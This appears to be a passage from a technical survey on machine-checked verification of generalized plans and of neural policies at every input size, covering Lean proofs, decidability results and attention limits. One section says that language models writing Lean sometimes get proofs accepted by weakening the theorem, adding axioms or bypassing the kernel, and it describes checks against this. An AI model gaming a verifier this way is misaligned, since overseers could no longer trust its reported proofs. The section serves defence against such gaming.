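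## Plans written by language models with machine-checked proofs

Fang and colleagues' method works only for plans of a restricted form. A proof assistant allows plans of any form because it only checks proofs, which its user must find. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model find the proofs. For 12 of 13 planning domains, GPT-5.6-Sol wrote a plan as a program and proved that the program solves every valid instance, regardless of the number of objects.

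### Lean and its kernel

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so a theorem can refer directly to the program that will run. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give a small example about passengers in a lift. If w passengers are waiting and r are riding, at least 2w + r boarding and leaving actions remain. When someone boards, w falls by one and r rises by one, so the bound should fall by exactly one:

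for all w and r: 2(w + 1) + r = 1 + 2w + (r + 1)

The Lean proof has two commands. One replaces the bound with its definition, and the other solves the remaining arithmetic. The theorem then holds for any number of passengers.

Lean expands such commands into a complete formal proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks the proof against the rules of Lean's logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel and the axioms can accept the theorem without reading the proof or knowing who wrote it. They still have to read the theorem to check that it states what they want to know.

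### From a planning domain to a theorem

In the Spanner domain from the previous section, a man collects single-use spanners on a one-way path from a shed to the loose nuts at a gate. A small instance has two nuts and a path from the shed through locations 1 and 2 to the gate, with one spanner at each of the two locations.

Planning researchers describe domains in a standard language called PDDL. A conventional program translates the PDDL description into Lean without using a language model. Each object becomes a number, and each predicate becomes a function that returns true or false. Each action schema becomes two functions, one that checks whether the action is possible and one that applies its changes. For example, a man can walk from one location to another if he is at the first and a link leads to the second. Afterward he is at the second location and no longer at the first, and everything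 else stays the same.

PDDL has no means of describing an instance family. Benchmark designers usually define the family only indirectly, through a program that generates test instances. Stein, Jain and colleagues instead require the user to write constraints on valid instances in Lean. For Spanner, these include:

- Every nut is loose at the start.
- There are at least as many spanners as nuts.
- No chain of links leads from a location back to itself.
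- The goal is to tighten every nut.

Unlike the first-order logic of Cui and colleagues' tool, Lean's logic can fully define chains of any length.

The constraints must also guarantee that every valid instance has a solution. If they allowed more nuts than spanners, the theorem would be false for every program, so no proof could exist. The researchers left out two domains, Minigrid and Visitall, because it was not straightforward to specify which instances have a solution.

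The user also supplies invariants, such as "every nut is either loose or tightened", and the language model has to prove that each action preserves them. Lean checks the proof, whereas Cui and colleagues' tool assumes that such conditions hold.

The plan is a function called solve, which takes a starting state s and a goal g and returns a list of actions. The model received the strategy as pseudocode from earlier work, which the researchers had checked and, where necessary, corrected. For Spanner, the model turned the strategy into about 100 lines of Lean. The man picks up every usable spanner at his location, walks on, and repeats this until no link leads any further. He then tightens each loose nut with an unused spanner. On the small instance, this takes seven actions: three walks, two pickups and two tightenings.

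The theorem to prove is:

for all s and g: if s is a valid start and g is a valid goal for s, then every action in solve(s, g) is possible when its turn comes, and the final state satisfies g

Since s can contain any number of objects, this one statement covers every size.

An informal proof for Spanner goes roughly as follows. The program counts down from the number of objects in the instance as the man walks, which ensures that it stops. His path never returns to an earlier location, so he reaches the gate in fewer steps than there are objects. He arrives with every usable spanner, and there are at least as many of these as loose nuts. Tightening a nut uses up one spanner, so he cannot run out while a nut is still loose. A formal proof must also include steps that a person would skip, such as showing that walking doesn't change which spanners are usable.

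### Proofs for 12 of 13 domains

Before anyone attempts a proof, Lean must accept the program, and the program must solve six small instances. GPT-5.6-Sol's programs passed both checks in all 13 domains, ten on the first attempt and three after one correction.

The model then received the program and a set of automatically generated lemmas about what each action changes and leaves unchanged. In the basic method, it wrote the whole proof at once. If Lean rejected the proof, the model received the error message and rewrote it in full, up to six times. This worked for seven domains. For the other six, the model replied on the first attempt that a complete proof was too complex to give in one piece.

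For those six, the researchers used an iterative method. The model first wrote a sketch stating all the lemmas likely to be needed, some of which it could leave unproved at first. Lean then checked the lemmas one at a time. When one failed, the model revised it and kept everything Lean had already accepted. The process stopped if the same lemma failed six times in a row, and a proof counted only when every lemma was proved. The method succeeded for five of the six domains.

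| Domain | Method | Exchanges with the model for the proof | Lemmas and definitions the model wrote for it | Total time, including the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | whole | 3 | 9 | 531 s |
| Ferry | whole | 3 | 7 | 690 s |
| Hiking | whole | 2 | 16 | 694 s |
| Grippers | whole | 3 | 23 | 780 s |
| Delivery | whole | 3 | 15 | 792 s |
| Logistics | whole | 3 | 46 | 1,182 s |
| Satellite | whole | 4 | 17 | 1,607 s |
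| Miconic | iterative | 11 | 27 | 1,506 s |
| Blocksworld | iterative | 24 | 42 | 1,819 s |
| Goldminer | iterative | 36 | 71 | 2,814 s |
| Spanner | iterative | 36 | 46 | 2,950 s |
| Rovers | iterative | 45 | 66 | 3,221 s |
| Transport | both failed | – | – | – |

In Transport, trucks with limited capacity deliver packages over a road network. The model's plan solved every instance in the easy and medium test sets of a 2023 planning competition, but the model did not find a proof that the plan is correct at every size. Such a proof may exist, or the plan may fail on an instance that the tests did not include.

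### Preventing a proof of the wrong theorem

Language models that write Lean code sometimes get it accepted without proving what they were supposed to prove. A model could add an assumption to the theorem, or redefine a symbol so that the same text states something easier. It could introduce an axiom that supplies the missing step, or use code that bypasses the kernel. Stein, Jain and colleagues ran four checks to prevent this:

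- They rejected code that changes how Lean interprets later code, such as new notation.
- They required the final file to contain the theorem exactly as they had written it.
- They rejected proofs that depend on any axiom beyond Lean's standard ones.
- They rebuilt the complete file from scratch and ran Lean's standalone checker on it.

The axiom check also catches unfinished proofs, because Lean records every gap as an extra axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends a stricter procedure in which a trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that theorem.

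The kernel itself can contain errors. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026, each of which let a specially constructed program get any statement accepted, even a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* explains that the second could be exploited even against comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not share the second error. However, Ramana Kumar, who discovered that error, showed that a single proof can exploit different errors in two checkers.

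The second error had already produced a false result. A report that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on it. (The conjecture is that halving even numbers and replacing odd n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1 eventually.)

### Tested programs and the cases they miss

Earlier language models wrote such plans in Python, without proofs. Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 a domain and a few training instances and asked for a program that needs no search. They repeated this ten times in each of seven domains and tested the programs on larger instances. The programs solved 90% of the instances in Delivery and Gripper but only 10% in Spanner, where GPT-4 often wrongly assumed that the man could walk back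 along the path.

Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, had the model write its strategy in pseudocode and corrected the pseudocode before turning it into Python. Their best setup solved an average of 82% of the test instances across 17 domains. In 14 domains, at least one program solved every test instance. The researchers then read these programs and concluded that they work for every instance the test generators can produce, at any size.

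The same reading showed where the programs would fail outside the generators' range. The Spanner program fails if the goal also specifies where the man must end up. The Satellite program may fail if an instrument is already on at the start, the same situation that exposed a bug in the program that Müller, Rudolph and colleagues tested.

If the user's constraints allow such cases, a machine-checked proof can't succeed until the program handles them. The theorem doesn't apply to cases the constraints exclude. For example, the Lean program for Spanner never reads its goal, and it is correct only because the constraints allow no goal except tightening every nut.

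In the Rovers domain, the best earlier Python program solved only 60% of the test instances. The new work produced a Lean program that provably solves every valid instance.

### Checking the constraints before use

A mistake in the constraints can make the theorem worthless even though the proof is valid. If the constraints contradict each other, no instance satisfies them, so the theorem holds for every program, including one that does nothing. If the constraints are too narrow, users may run the program on instances the theorem doesn't cover. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary software, where a program can pass verification against a specification too weak to capture the intended behavior.

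Pereira and colleagues' planner, LeanPlan, tests its assumptions on each new instance. It searches for a shortest plan using a heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first plan the search returns is as short as possible. To prove that it never overestimates at any problem size, it is enough to show that the estimate is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than one. A plan with k actions must bring the estimate down to zero, so the estimate cannot have started above k.

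For Spanner, the heuristic adds the number of loose nuts, the number of spanners still missing and the distance to the gate. In the small instance above, this gives 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so the seven-action plan is as short as possible.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics and Lean proofs for all 13 domains in this study, at an average cost of about $17 per domain. The model chose the assumptions, but they had to hold for every training instance, which ruled out contradictory assumptions. The planner rejects any new instance that violates them. It rejected three of 1,170 test instances, all in one domain. The checks also exposed an error in a competition's training set, where a tile counted as clear although a robot was standing on it.

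LeanPlan solved 348 of the test instances within five minutes each, compared with 272 for Scorpion, a leading planner that has no such proofs. It refused the rest or ran out of time or memory on them. LeanPlan's theorem guarantees that any plan it returns is a shortest one, whereas the theorem of Stein, Jain and colleagues guarantees that the program returns a correct plan. Their constraints could serve the same purpose as LeanPlan's if a program tested each instance against them before running `solve`.

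### Other proofs about agents and programs

Pereira and colleagues name a 2022 proof in Isabelle, another proof assistant, as the closest earlier work. Mohammad Abdulaziz, Florian Pommerening and Augusto Corrêa proved there that in instances of every size of Miconic, the domain with lifts and passengers, some action always lowers a particular estimate until the goal is reached. An agent that keeps choosing such actions therefore solves every instance.

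Most work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, concerns ordinary programs. The programmer adds loop invariants and other annotations, and an SMT solver checks them. In *AxDafny* (2026), a language model writes both the program and the annotations. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) starts from a finished program and blocks every change to its logic, so the model cannot make the proof easier by altering the program. With *DafnyPro*, Claude Sonnet 3.5 produced correct proofs for 86% of the programs in a standard benchmark, 16 percentage points more than without it.

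Language-model agents are harder to verify because many of their properties have no exact definition. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) represents an agent's workflow in Lean. Lean or Python code checks the properties that a program can decide, and a language model judges those that require interpretation. A property that depends on such a judgment has no proof, even if the rest of the workflow does.

### What the theorem leaves out

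The proof applies to the Lean version of the domain. Stein, Jain and colleagues argue on paper that their translation from PDDL preserves the meaning, but Lean doesn't check this argument. Any inaccuracy in the PDDL description would also carry over into the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover the software that runs the plan. The blog post *who watches the watchers* describes tests of lean-zip, a program with machine-checked proofs. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file caused a memory error in Lean's runtime, and the tests also found a bug in a part of lean-zip that reads archives.

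The guarantee covers the program, which a person can read, not the language model that wrote it. If GPT-5.6-Sol chose the man's actions directly, the proof would not apply to its choices.

The theorem also covers only whether the plan reaches the goal and whether each action is possible. In Spanner, the man picks up every usable spanner he passes, so with 50 spanners on the path he arrives carrying 50. If carrying more than ten were dangerous, the proof would still be valid. To rule out such plans, the user would have to add a condition to the theorem that covers every state the plan passes through, and the model would have to change the program and prove the new theorem.

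Finally, solve computes all its actions in advance from a complete description of the starting state, and it assumes that each action has exactly its described effect. If a spanner breaks before it has tightened a nut, the remaining actions may be impossible. Running solve again from the current state might help, but the theorem may not apply, because once the man has tightened one nut, the state violates the constraint that every nut is loose. To cover such restarts, the constraints would have to allow partly finished instances and count only working spanners that the man is carrying or can still reach.

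## Where verifying a network for all input sizes is impossible

GPT-5.6-Sol had to find a separate proof for each program it wrote, and for one domain it found none. An algorithm that could always determine from any network's weights whether the network's outputs are safe would remove this uncertainty. Such algorithms exist for ReLU networks with a fixed number of inputs, although they can be slow. For networks that accept inputs of any size, whether such an algorithm exists depends on the architecture, how the network stores numbers and which inputs it may receive.

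The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether some input, of any size, makes the network give a particular unwanted output. An algorithm for this would also decide whether all inputs give acceptable outputs, because that is true exactly when no input gives an unacceptable one.

### Word puzzles written as graphs

Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* that no algorithm can answer this question for GNNs that classify whole graphs. Such a network runs its layers, sums the results over all nodes and passes the total through a small feed-forward network. The theorem applies if graphs can have any number of nodes and nodes can have enough neighbors and rich enough labels (the numbers they start with).

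The proof uses Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle from 1946. A player has a few kinds of tile, with an unlimited supply of each. Every tile has one word on top and another on the bottom, and the player must lay tiles in a row so that the top and the bottom spell the same word. Sälzer and Lange's example has three kinds:

| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

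The row 1, 3, 1, 2 is a solution, since it gives aabbaaabb on both sides. This solution is easy to find, but no algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

Sälzer and Lange turn any set of tiles into a network that outputs 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. That graph encodes the solution in two chains of nodes, one for the letters of the top word and one for those of the bottom word. In the example, each chain has nine nodes. Edges between the chains mark where each tile starts. With some extra nodes and labels, the network can check each node's part of the solution by comparing that node's numbers with sums over its neighbors.

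The network needs just one layer for these checks. To test whether a number x is at most m, it computes

ReLU(ReLU(x − m) − ReLU(x − m − 1))

This is 0 if x ≤ m, and otherwise positive but at most 1. For m = 2, it gives 0 at x = 2, 0.5 at x = 2.5 and 1 at x = 5. The network adds up the results of all tests at all nodes. No result is negative, so the total is 0 only if every node passes every test. An algorithm that could decide whether the network ever outputs 0 would therefore solve every tile puzzle.

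### Arithmetic by counting nodes

*Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025) gives a shorter proof for networks with a global readout, where every node receives a sum over all nodes of the graph at each layer. A policy that reads a total for the whole fleet has such a readout.

This proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a set of equations built from addition and multiplication has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can do this in every case. The network's input graph represents a proposed solution. Labels give each node one or more tags, and the value of a variable is the number of nodes with its tag.

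To check r = p + q, the network only has to compare three global sums. Multiplication needs an additional label y. In slightly simplified form, r = p × q becomes three conditions:

- Every node with tag q has a y equal to the number of nodes with tag p.
- Every other node has y = 0.
- The sum of y over all nodes equals the number of nodes with tag r.

This graph of six nodes encodes 6 = 2 × 3:

| Node | Tags | y |
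|---|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, r | 2 |
| 2 | p, q, r | 2 |
| 3 | q, r | 2 |
| 4 | r | 0 |
| 5 | r | 0 |
| 6 | r | 0 |

Three nodes have tag q, and each contributes 2 to the sum of y, so the sum is p × q. A ReLU network can check all three conditions for each equation, so some graph passes all the checks exactly when the equations have a solution. The labels must be able to hold arbitrarily large numbers, but the construction uses no edges, so limiting how many neighbors a node may have would not make the problem decidable.

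Limiting the size of the numbers doesn't make verification possible either if the graph is undirected, meaning that both ends of an edge receive information from each other. Truncated ReLU is ReLU capped at 1, so no node can compute with a large y. Schwarzentruber encodes multiplication in the edges instead. Each p node must have as many r neighbors as there are q nodes in the whole graph, and each r node must have exactly one p neighbor. For 2 × 3, two p nodes have three r neighbors each, which makes six r nodes.

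### Small neighborhoods

The problem becomes decidable for many networks whose nodes read only their neighbors. Suppose the network has no global sum, its output concerns a single node, and each node's degree (its number of neighbors) is at most some fixed number. Each layer passes information along one edge, so after two layers a node's output depends only on nodes at most two steps away. If the maximum degree is 3, there are at most 10 such nodes however large the graph is, because the node itself, its neighbors and their neighbors number at most 1 + 3 + 6.

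Sälzer and Lange prove that it is enough to check trees, which are graphs without loops. If a neighborhood contains a loop, one can unfold it into a tree by copying every node reachable by more than one route. The copies keep the original labels, and the output stays the same. For each tree shape, the GNN becomes an ordinary feed-forward network whose inputs are the labels of the tree's nodes, and existing algorithms can decide whether that network can produce an unwanted output.

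At degree 3 and two layers, there are only 20 shapes, so 20 checks cover graphs of every size. The number grows quickly with the degree and the number of layers:

| Maximum degree | Layers | Nodes in the largest tree | Tree shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 22 | 286 |
| 4 | 3 | 53 | 82,251 |
| 10 | 3 | 911 | about 10⁴³ |

The checks also assume that every tree of bounded degree is a possible input. If the instance family contains only certain graphs, such as rectangular floor plans, some trees may not match any neighborhood in those graphs. Passing on all trees still proves the result for the family, but a failure may be a false alarm.

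Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem becomes undecidable again if the input condition can require a node connected to all others. A dispatcher that exchanges data with every robot would be such a node. It can collect the test results of the whole graph, so the argument from the tile puzzle still applies.

Current GNN verifiers do not enumerate tree shapes. GNNV, which Tumlin and colleagues published in September 2026, extracts a node's neighborhood when it checks a prediction about that node, going one step outward for each network layer. But it takes this neighborhood from one given graph, so the result holds only for that graph.

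One could use such a tool to prove a network safe for all sizes by running it on every tree shape, with label ranges wide enough to cover every permitted input. GNNV never misses an unsafe output, so a pass on every shape would prove safety for networks whose nodes add up their neighbors' numbers. But its approximation of ReLU becomes looser as the ranges widen, so it could fail to verify a safe network.

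### Capped neurons and one-way edges

Verification remains decidable for some networks even if nodes may have any number of neighbors. In *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024) studied graphs with colored nodes, whose colors the network reads as zeros and ones.

They first show that with truncated ReLU and fractions as weights, every layer can produce only finitely many values. Suppose a neuron divides the number of red neighbors by 4 and applies truncated ReLU. Its output is 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1, and a node with four red neighbors gets the same output as one with 4,000. The next layer adds multiples of such fractions and truncates the sum, so it also has finitely many values. An algorithm can compute in advance a finite list that includes every possible value. The weights must be fractions because a neuron that computes √2·a − b from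 two counts a and b can take infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

A node's output can still depend on counts of any size. If a neuron subtracts the number of blue neighbors from the number of red ones, truncated ReLU gives 1 whenever there are more red neighbors than blue, even if there are thousands of each. Benedikt and colleagues therefore translate the network into a logic that can compare weighted counts. For example, a formula might state that twice the number of red neighbors minus the number of blue neighbors is at least 5. If the network reads only neighbors, an algorithm can decide whether some finite graph satisfies the formula, and the problem is PSPACE-complete.

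With ordinary ReLU, the problem is still decidable, though harder, if information flows only one way along each edge, but it is undecidable if information flows both ways. This is because a central node can then add up the numbers of all its neighbors and send the total back, which gives them a global sum even though no layer has a global readout. Robots that sense each other fall into the undecidable case unless something limits how many neighbors each can have.

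### Numbers with a fixed number of bits

The undecidability proofs so far need numbers or counts with no upper limit, but a quantized network stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard proved that verifying quantized GNNs without a global readout is PSPACE-complete. Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to quantized GNNs with a global readout in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*.

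Some verification questions combine a condition on the input with one on the output. One example is whether the network classifies every power plant with more than a thousand users as essential. Another is whether it can ever classify a wind farm with a total capacity below 12 megawatts as essential. The second kind of question is NEXPTIME-complete. A computer can check a proposed solution to a NEXPTIME problem in exponential time, but finding one may take much longer. The first kind is complete for coNEXPTIME, the corresponding class for proving that no counterexample exists.

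The problem is decidable because there are only finitely many kinds of node. Two nodes are the same kind if the network computes the same intermediate results at both. With 8-bit numbers and 20 intermediate results, there are at most 2¹⁶⁰ kinds, or about 10⁴⁸. The algorithm determines how many nodes of each kind a graph would need for every sum to be correct. These counts can be arbitrarily large, but sums that exceed the largest representable number stay at a special maximum value.

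When there is no readout, an algorithm can examine a neighborhood one branch at a time, reusing the same memory for each. A readout adds global totals that must be the same for every node, so the algorithm has to consider all the nodes together.

The proof assumes that adding a number k times gives the same result as multiplying it by k. This holds for some fixed-point formats, but not for the floating-point numbers many networks use, because rounding can make the results differ. Switching to smaller formats often reduces accuracy only slightly. In tests on protein data, Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of their networks stayed close to the originals.

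If the user sets a maximum number of nodes, the problem becomes NP-complete, but the answer covers only graphs up to that size.

### Transformers and state space models

Policies that read their own history or a list of objects receive sequences instead of graphs. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a whole sequence at once and gives one answer, accepts at least one sequence.

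They proved this undecidable for encoders with hard attention, which puts all its weight on the highest-scoring positions. The proof again encodes a puzzle, this time about arranging square tiles in a triangle. Row 0 has one tile, row 1 has two, and so on. Some tiles cannot lie next to or below certain others, the first and last tiles are given, and the triangle can have any number of rows. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a valid triangle exists.

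The input sequence lists the tiles row by row:

| Row | Positions in the sequence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

The tile below a tile in row i is i + 1 positions later. For example, position 5 in row 2 lies above position 8. The encoder's first two layers compute the row and column of each position. In the third layer, attention looks up the next tile and the tile below, and small feed-forward networks check whether the tiles fit together. The fourth layer collects the results at the last position. The problem stays undecidable even if the encoder's precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, because that is enough bits to compute positions.

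The problem becomes decidable when the encoder's numbers have a fixed number of bits. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show this first for encoders whose position signals repeat after a fixed number of steps. If such an encoder accepts any sequence, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in a polynomial of the encoder's size. Any longer sequence contains a piece whose removal doesn't change the answer, because rounding removes the difference. This bound is a cutoff, but it is usually far too large to test every sequence up to that length.

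The undecidability proof relies on hard attention. Most transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange leave open whether the result also holds for exact computation with softmax.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, obtained similar results for state space models. These read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. For each new item x, a layer updates its memory h by

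new h = A(x)·h + b(x)

where A(x) is a matrix and b(x) a list of numbers. The proof of undecidability simulates a machine with two counters, like the proof for token rings in which the token carries a value. The input sequence is a claimed record of the machine's steps. At each step, the memory adds or subtracts 1, so it always holds the counters' values, and later layers check that every step followed the machine's rules. The same question is undecidable for recurrent networks, as Bollig's lecture notes explain.

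With a fixed number of bits, the network's memory has only finitely many possible states. An algorithm can track the current state through the sequence and discard earlier ones, which requires only polynomial space if the number of bits is small.

### The results by architecture

The table shows whether an algorithm can decide if some input produces a given output. "Exact" means unlimited precision, and "global sum" means a readout at every layer.

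| Network | Numbers | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN that classifies whole graphs, ReLU | exact | graphs of any size | undecidable |
| GNN, neighbors only, ReLU | exact | graphs of bounded degree | decidable |
| GNN, neighbors only, ReLU | exact | information flows one way along edges | NEXPTIME-complete |
| GNN, neighbors only, ReLU | exact | information flows both ways | undecidable |
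| GNN, neighbors only, truncated ReLU | exact | any graph | PSPACE-complete |
| GNN with global sum, ReLU | exact | any graph | undecidable |
| GNN with global sum, truncated ReLU | exact | information flows both ways | undecidable |
| GNN with global sum, truncated ReLU | exact, whole-number weights | information flows one way | NEXPTIME-complete |
| GNN, neighbors only | fixed number of bits | directed graphs | PSPACE-complete |
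| GNN with global sum | fixed number of bits | directed graphs | NEXPTIME-complete |
| GNN with global sum | fixed number of bits | graphs up to a given size | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder, hard attention | exact, or bits grow with log of length | any length | undecidable |
| Transformer encoder, repeating position signals | fixed number of bits | any length | in NEXPTIME |
| Transformer encoder, any position signals | fixed number of bits | any length | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
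| Transformer encoder, hard attention | exact | up to a given length | NP-complete |
| State space model | exact, or bits grow with log of length | any length | undecidable |
| State space model, diagonal | fixed number of bits | any length | PSPACE-complete |
| State space model, time-invariant | fixed number of bits | any length | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| State space model | exact | up to a given length | NP-complete |

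In a diagonal model, each number in memory has its own update factor, which can depend on the current item. A time-invariant model uses the same matrix A for every item.

The two rows for sequences up to a given length measure running time against the length limit itself. A limit of a million has only seven digits, so the transformer problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete when running time is measured against the number of digits instead. Similarly, the PSPACE results for state space models measure running time against the number of bits per stored number.

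### What undecidability leaves possible

Like Apt and Kozen's theorem for protocols, these results rule out an algorithm that works for every network in a class, but many individual networks in the class have easy proofs. Suppose robots sense each other, and each sets its speed to

ReLU(5 − 2s)

where s is the sum of the signals from its neighbors. Each neighbor sends a number that is never negative and is at least 1 if the neighbor is close. With three close neighbors, s is at least 3, so 5 − 2s is negative and the robot stops. This holds for any number of robots and neighbors. Yet the network belongs to one of the undecidable classes, because it uses ReLU and information flows both ways.

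As with protocols, a program that checks every graph structure, one size after another, eventually finds an unwanted output if one exists. For the undecidable classes, no method can do this and also confirm that each safe network is safe.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange note that their theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, which sometimes return "unknown". Examples include a verifier that uses bounds on the network's values and a person or language model that writes a proof for one network. Designers can also choose an architecture from one of the decidable classes.

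A decidable verification problem can still be impractical to solve. Some instances of a NEXPTIME-complete problem take an enormous amount of computation, although a particular network may be much easier to verify.

### From one output to a closed loop

An answer about a single output does not determine whether the closed loop is safe, because an unwanted output does no harm if the loop never reaches the input that triggers it. Bollig notes that requirements for a network used as a controller usually combine numerical and timing conditions, such as "whenever x reaches a threshold, it soon falls below it again".

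Single-output checks can serve as steps in a proof by inductive invariant. If the invariant concerns pairs of neighboring robots, checking that every move preserves it involves both robots' actions and the environment's response. With degree 3 and two layers, the two actions depend on at most 14 nodes: the two robots, their 4 other neighbors and 8 nodes one edge further out. A finite number of checks can therefore cover every fleet size if the invariant and the robots' movements can be written as linear conditions on these nodes.

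But someone still has to find the invariant, and no algorithm can do that for every safe system. Quantizing everything removes this obstacle for a single agent, because the closed loop then has finitely many states and can't represent the exact numbers that Akintunde and colleagues' undecidability proof relies on. Quantizing doesn't help for fleets of every size, because a small quantized network can reproduce any finite table of rules. A line of robots with such networks can therefore simulate a Turing machine, as the line of processes in Esparza's proof does.

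## Which assumptions fail for neural policies, and what restores them

Proofs that cover every size rely on limits to what agents can do. For example, agents may be unable to count one another, or may react only to their neighbors. Protocol designers write these limits into the rules, but training a network doesn't create them unless the architecture enforces them. A policy that lacks one can still behave perfectly at every size used in training.

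### Counting other agents

In the zero-one abstraction, agents can react to which actions occur but not to how many agents take them. A GNN that sums over its neighbors can break this limit with a single neuron. If each neighbor sends the number 1, the sum is the number of neighbors, n. A neuron that subtracts N from it and applies ReLU computes

max(0, n − N)

The result is 0 for up to N neighbors and positive beyond that, and later layers can turn a positive number into any action. The architecture alone therefore doesn't guarantee any cutoff c, because setting N = c gives a policy that behaves the same at every size up to c but can crash at a larger one.

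Taking a maximum instead of a sum removes the problem if neighbors can send only signals from a fixed list and each signal has its own yes-or-no entry. The maximum then shows which signals are present but not how many neighbors send each. The network keeps more information if it receives a capped count, min(count, k), for each signal. With k = 4, a robot can still follow the rule "enter the aisle only if fewer than four robots are in it", although it can't distinguish 4 robots from 400. Three signals with a cap of 4 have 5³ = 125 combinations of counts, so a verifier can evaluate the network on all of them.

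The cap has to apply to each count before the network combines the counts. Truncated ReLU, which makes many verification problems decidable, caps only the combined result. Applied to n − N, where n is the number of neighbors, it gives 0 up to N neighbors and 1 beyond, so the policy's behavior can still change at any size.

Capped counts exclude rules about shares, such as "stay out if 40% of the fleet is inside", because those rules need both the number of robots inside and the fleet size. Capping the counts also doesn't change the environment. If a floor can carry only 50 robots, the 51st is dangerous no matter what the policy observes.

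### Attention that weakens as items are added

Attention takes a weighted average, so it can't add up a crowd as a sum does. But its weights depend on the number of items. If one item's score exceeds the equal scores of all others by g, its softmax weight among n items is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

| Items (n) | Weight at g = 5 | Weight at g = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 96% |
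| 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 18% |

At g = 10, the weight falls below one half once n reaches 22,028. A robot that brakes only when more than half of its attention is on an obstacle would brake with 22,027 items in view but not with 22,028.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos et al., 2024) proves that training can't prevent this. If the highest and lowest scores among n items differ by at most δ, no item has a weight above e^δ/n. In a transformer with a finite vocabulary, one such δ holds for all input lengths, because the token values are bounded and both feed-forward layers and averaging keep them bounded. So in any attention head that covers the whole input, every weight approaches zero as the input grows.

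They also measured δ in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. δ averaged 5.69 over the attention heads, with a maximum of 14.78. If one token among 4,000 had a lead of 5.69 over equal competitors, it would get about 7% of the attention weight.

Local attention solves this by limiting how many robots share the attention weight. If a robot attends only to its ten nearest neighbors, a neighbor whose score leads the others by 10 gets at least 99.96% of the weight, however large the fleet is, but the robot can't react to anything farther away. Local attention may also be easier to verify. *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) bounds how much the weights can change when the scores change, and this bound grows exponentially with the spread of the scores. In one of its examples, a token that attends only to the three tokens before it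 has a smaller spread than one that attends to everything, although having fewer items to average over loosens the bound.

Another repair sharpens the softmax as the input grows. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) replaces the base e with a power of n, which changes the weight to

n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

where s is a constant. If g is larger than 1/s, the weight approaches 1 as n grows, and if g is smaller, it approaches 0. With s = 0.5 and g = 3, the weight is 91% among 100 items and 99% among 10,000. The lead an item needs no longer grows with n, but the weights still change with n, so a proof has to cover their whole range.

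Switching a trained network to hard attention, which keeps only the highest-scoring item, can make it less accurate. Veličković and colleagues explain that this happens because the large weights that produce sharp scores also make the wrong item more likely to score highest.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, measured what hard attention can and can't repair. The task was to find the item with the highest priority in a set. All networks trained on sets of at most 16 items, and the table shows how often they were right on sets of 4,096:

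| Network | Soft attention | Hard attention |
|---|---|---|
| scores each item separately, trained with soft attention | 17.6% | 36.3% |
| compares priorities directly, trained with a soft count | 42% | at least 99.96% |
| compares priorities directly, trained with a hard count | – | at least 99.95% |

The columns of the first two rows use the same weights. The network in the first row had learned to favor some classes of item by 2 to 6 thousandths of the priority range. This bias hardly matters with 16 items, but with 4,096, neighboring priorities are usually much closer together than that, so hard attention reliably picks the wrong item. Comparing the priorities directly removes the bias.

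Mohsenvand's layer keeps a state for every pair of items and updates it using every possible third item, so ten times as many items take a thousand times as much work. Its strictest version also loses some arithmetic because it passes on only the results of comparisons. When the task was to decide whether line segments cross, a version that keeps real numbers was right in 99.33% of cases, while the strictest version was right in 44.30%, even when it received the product of coordinates the task requires. A robot would face the same problem when checking whether two planned paths cross.

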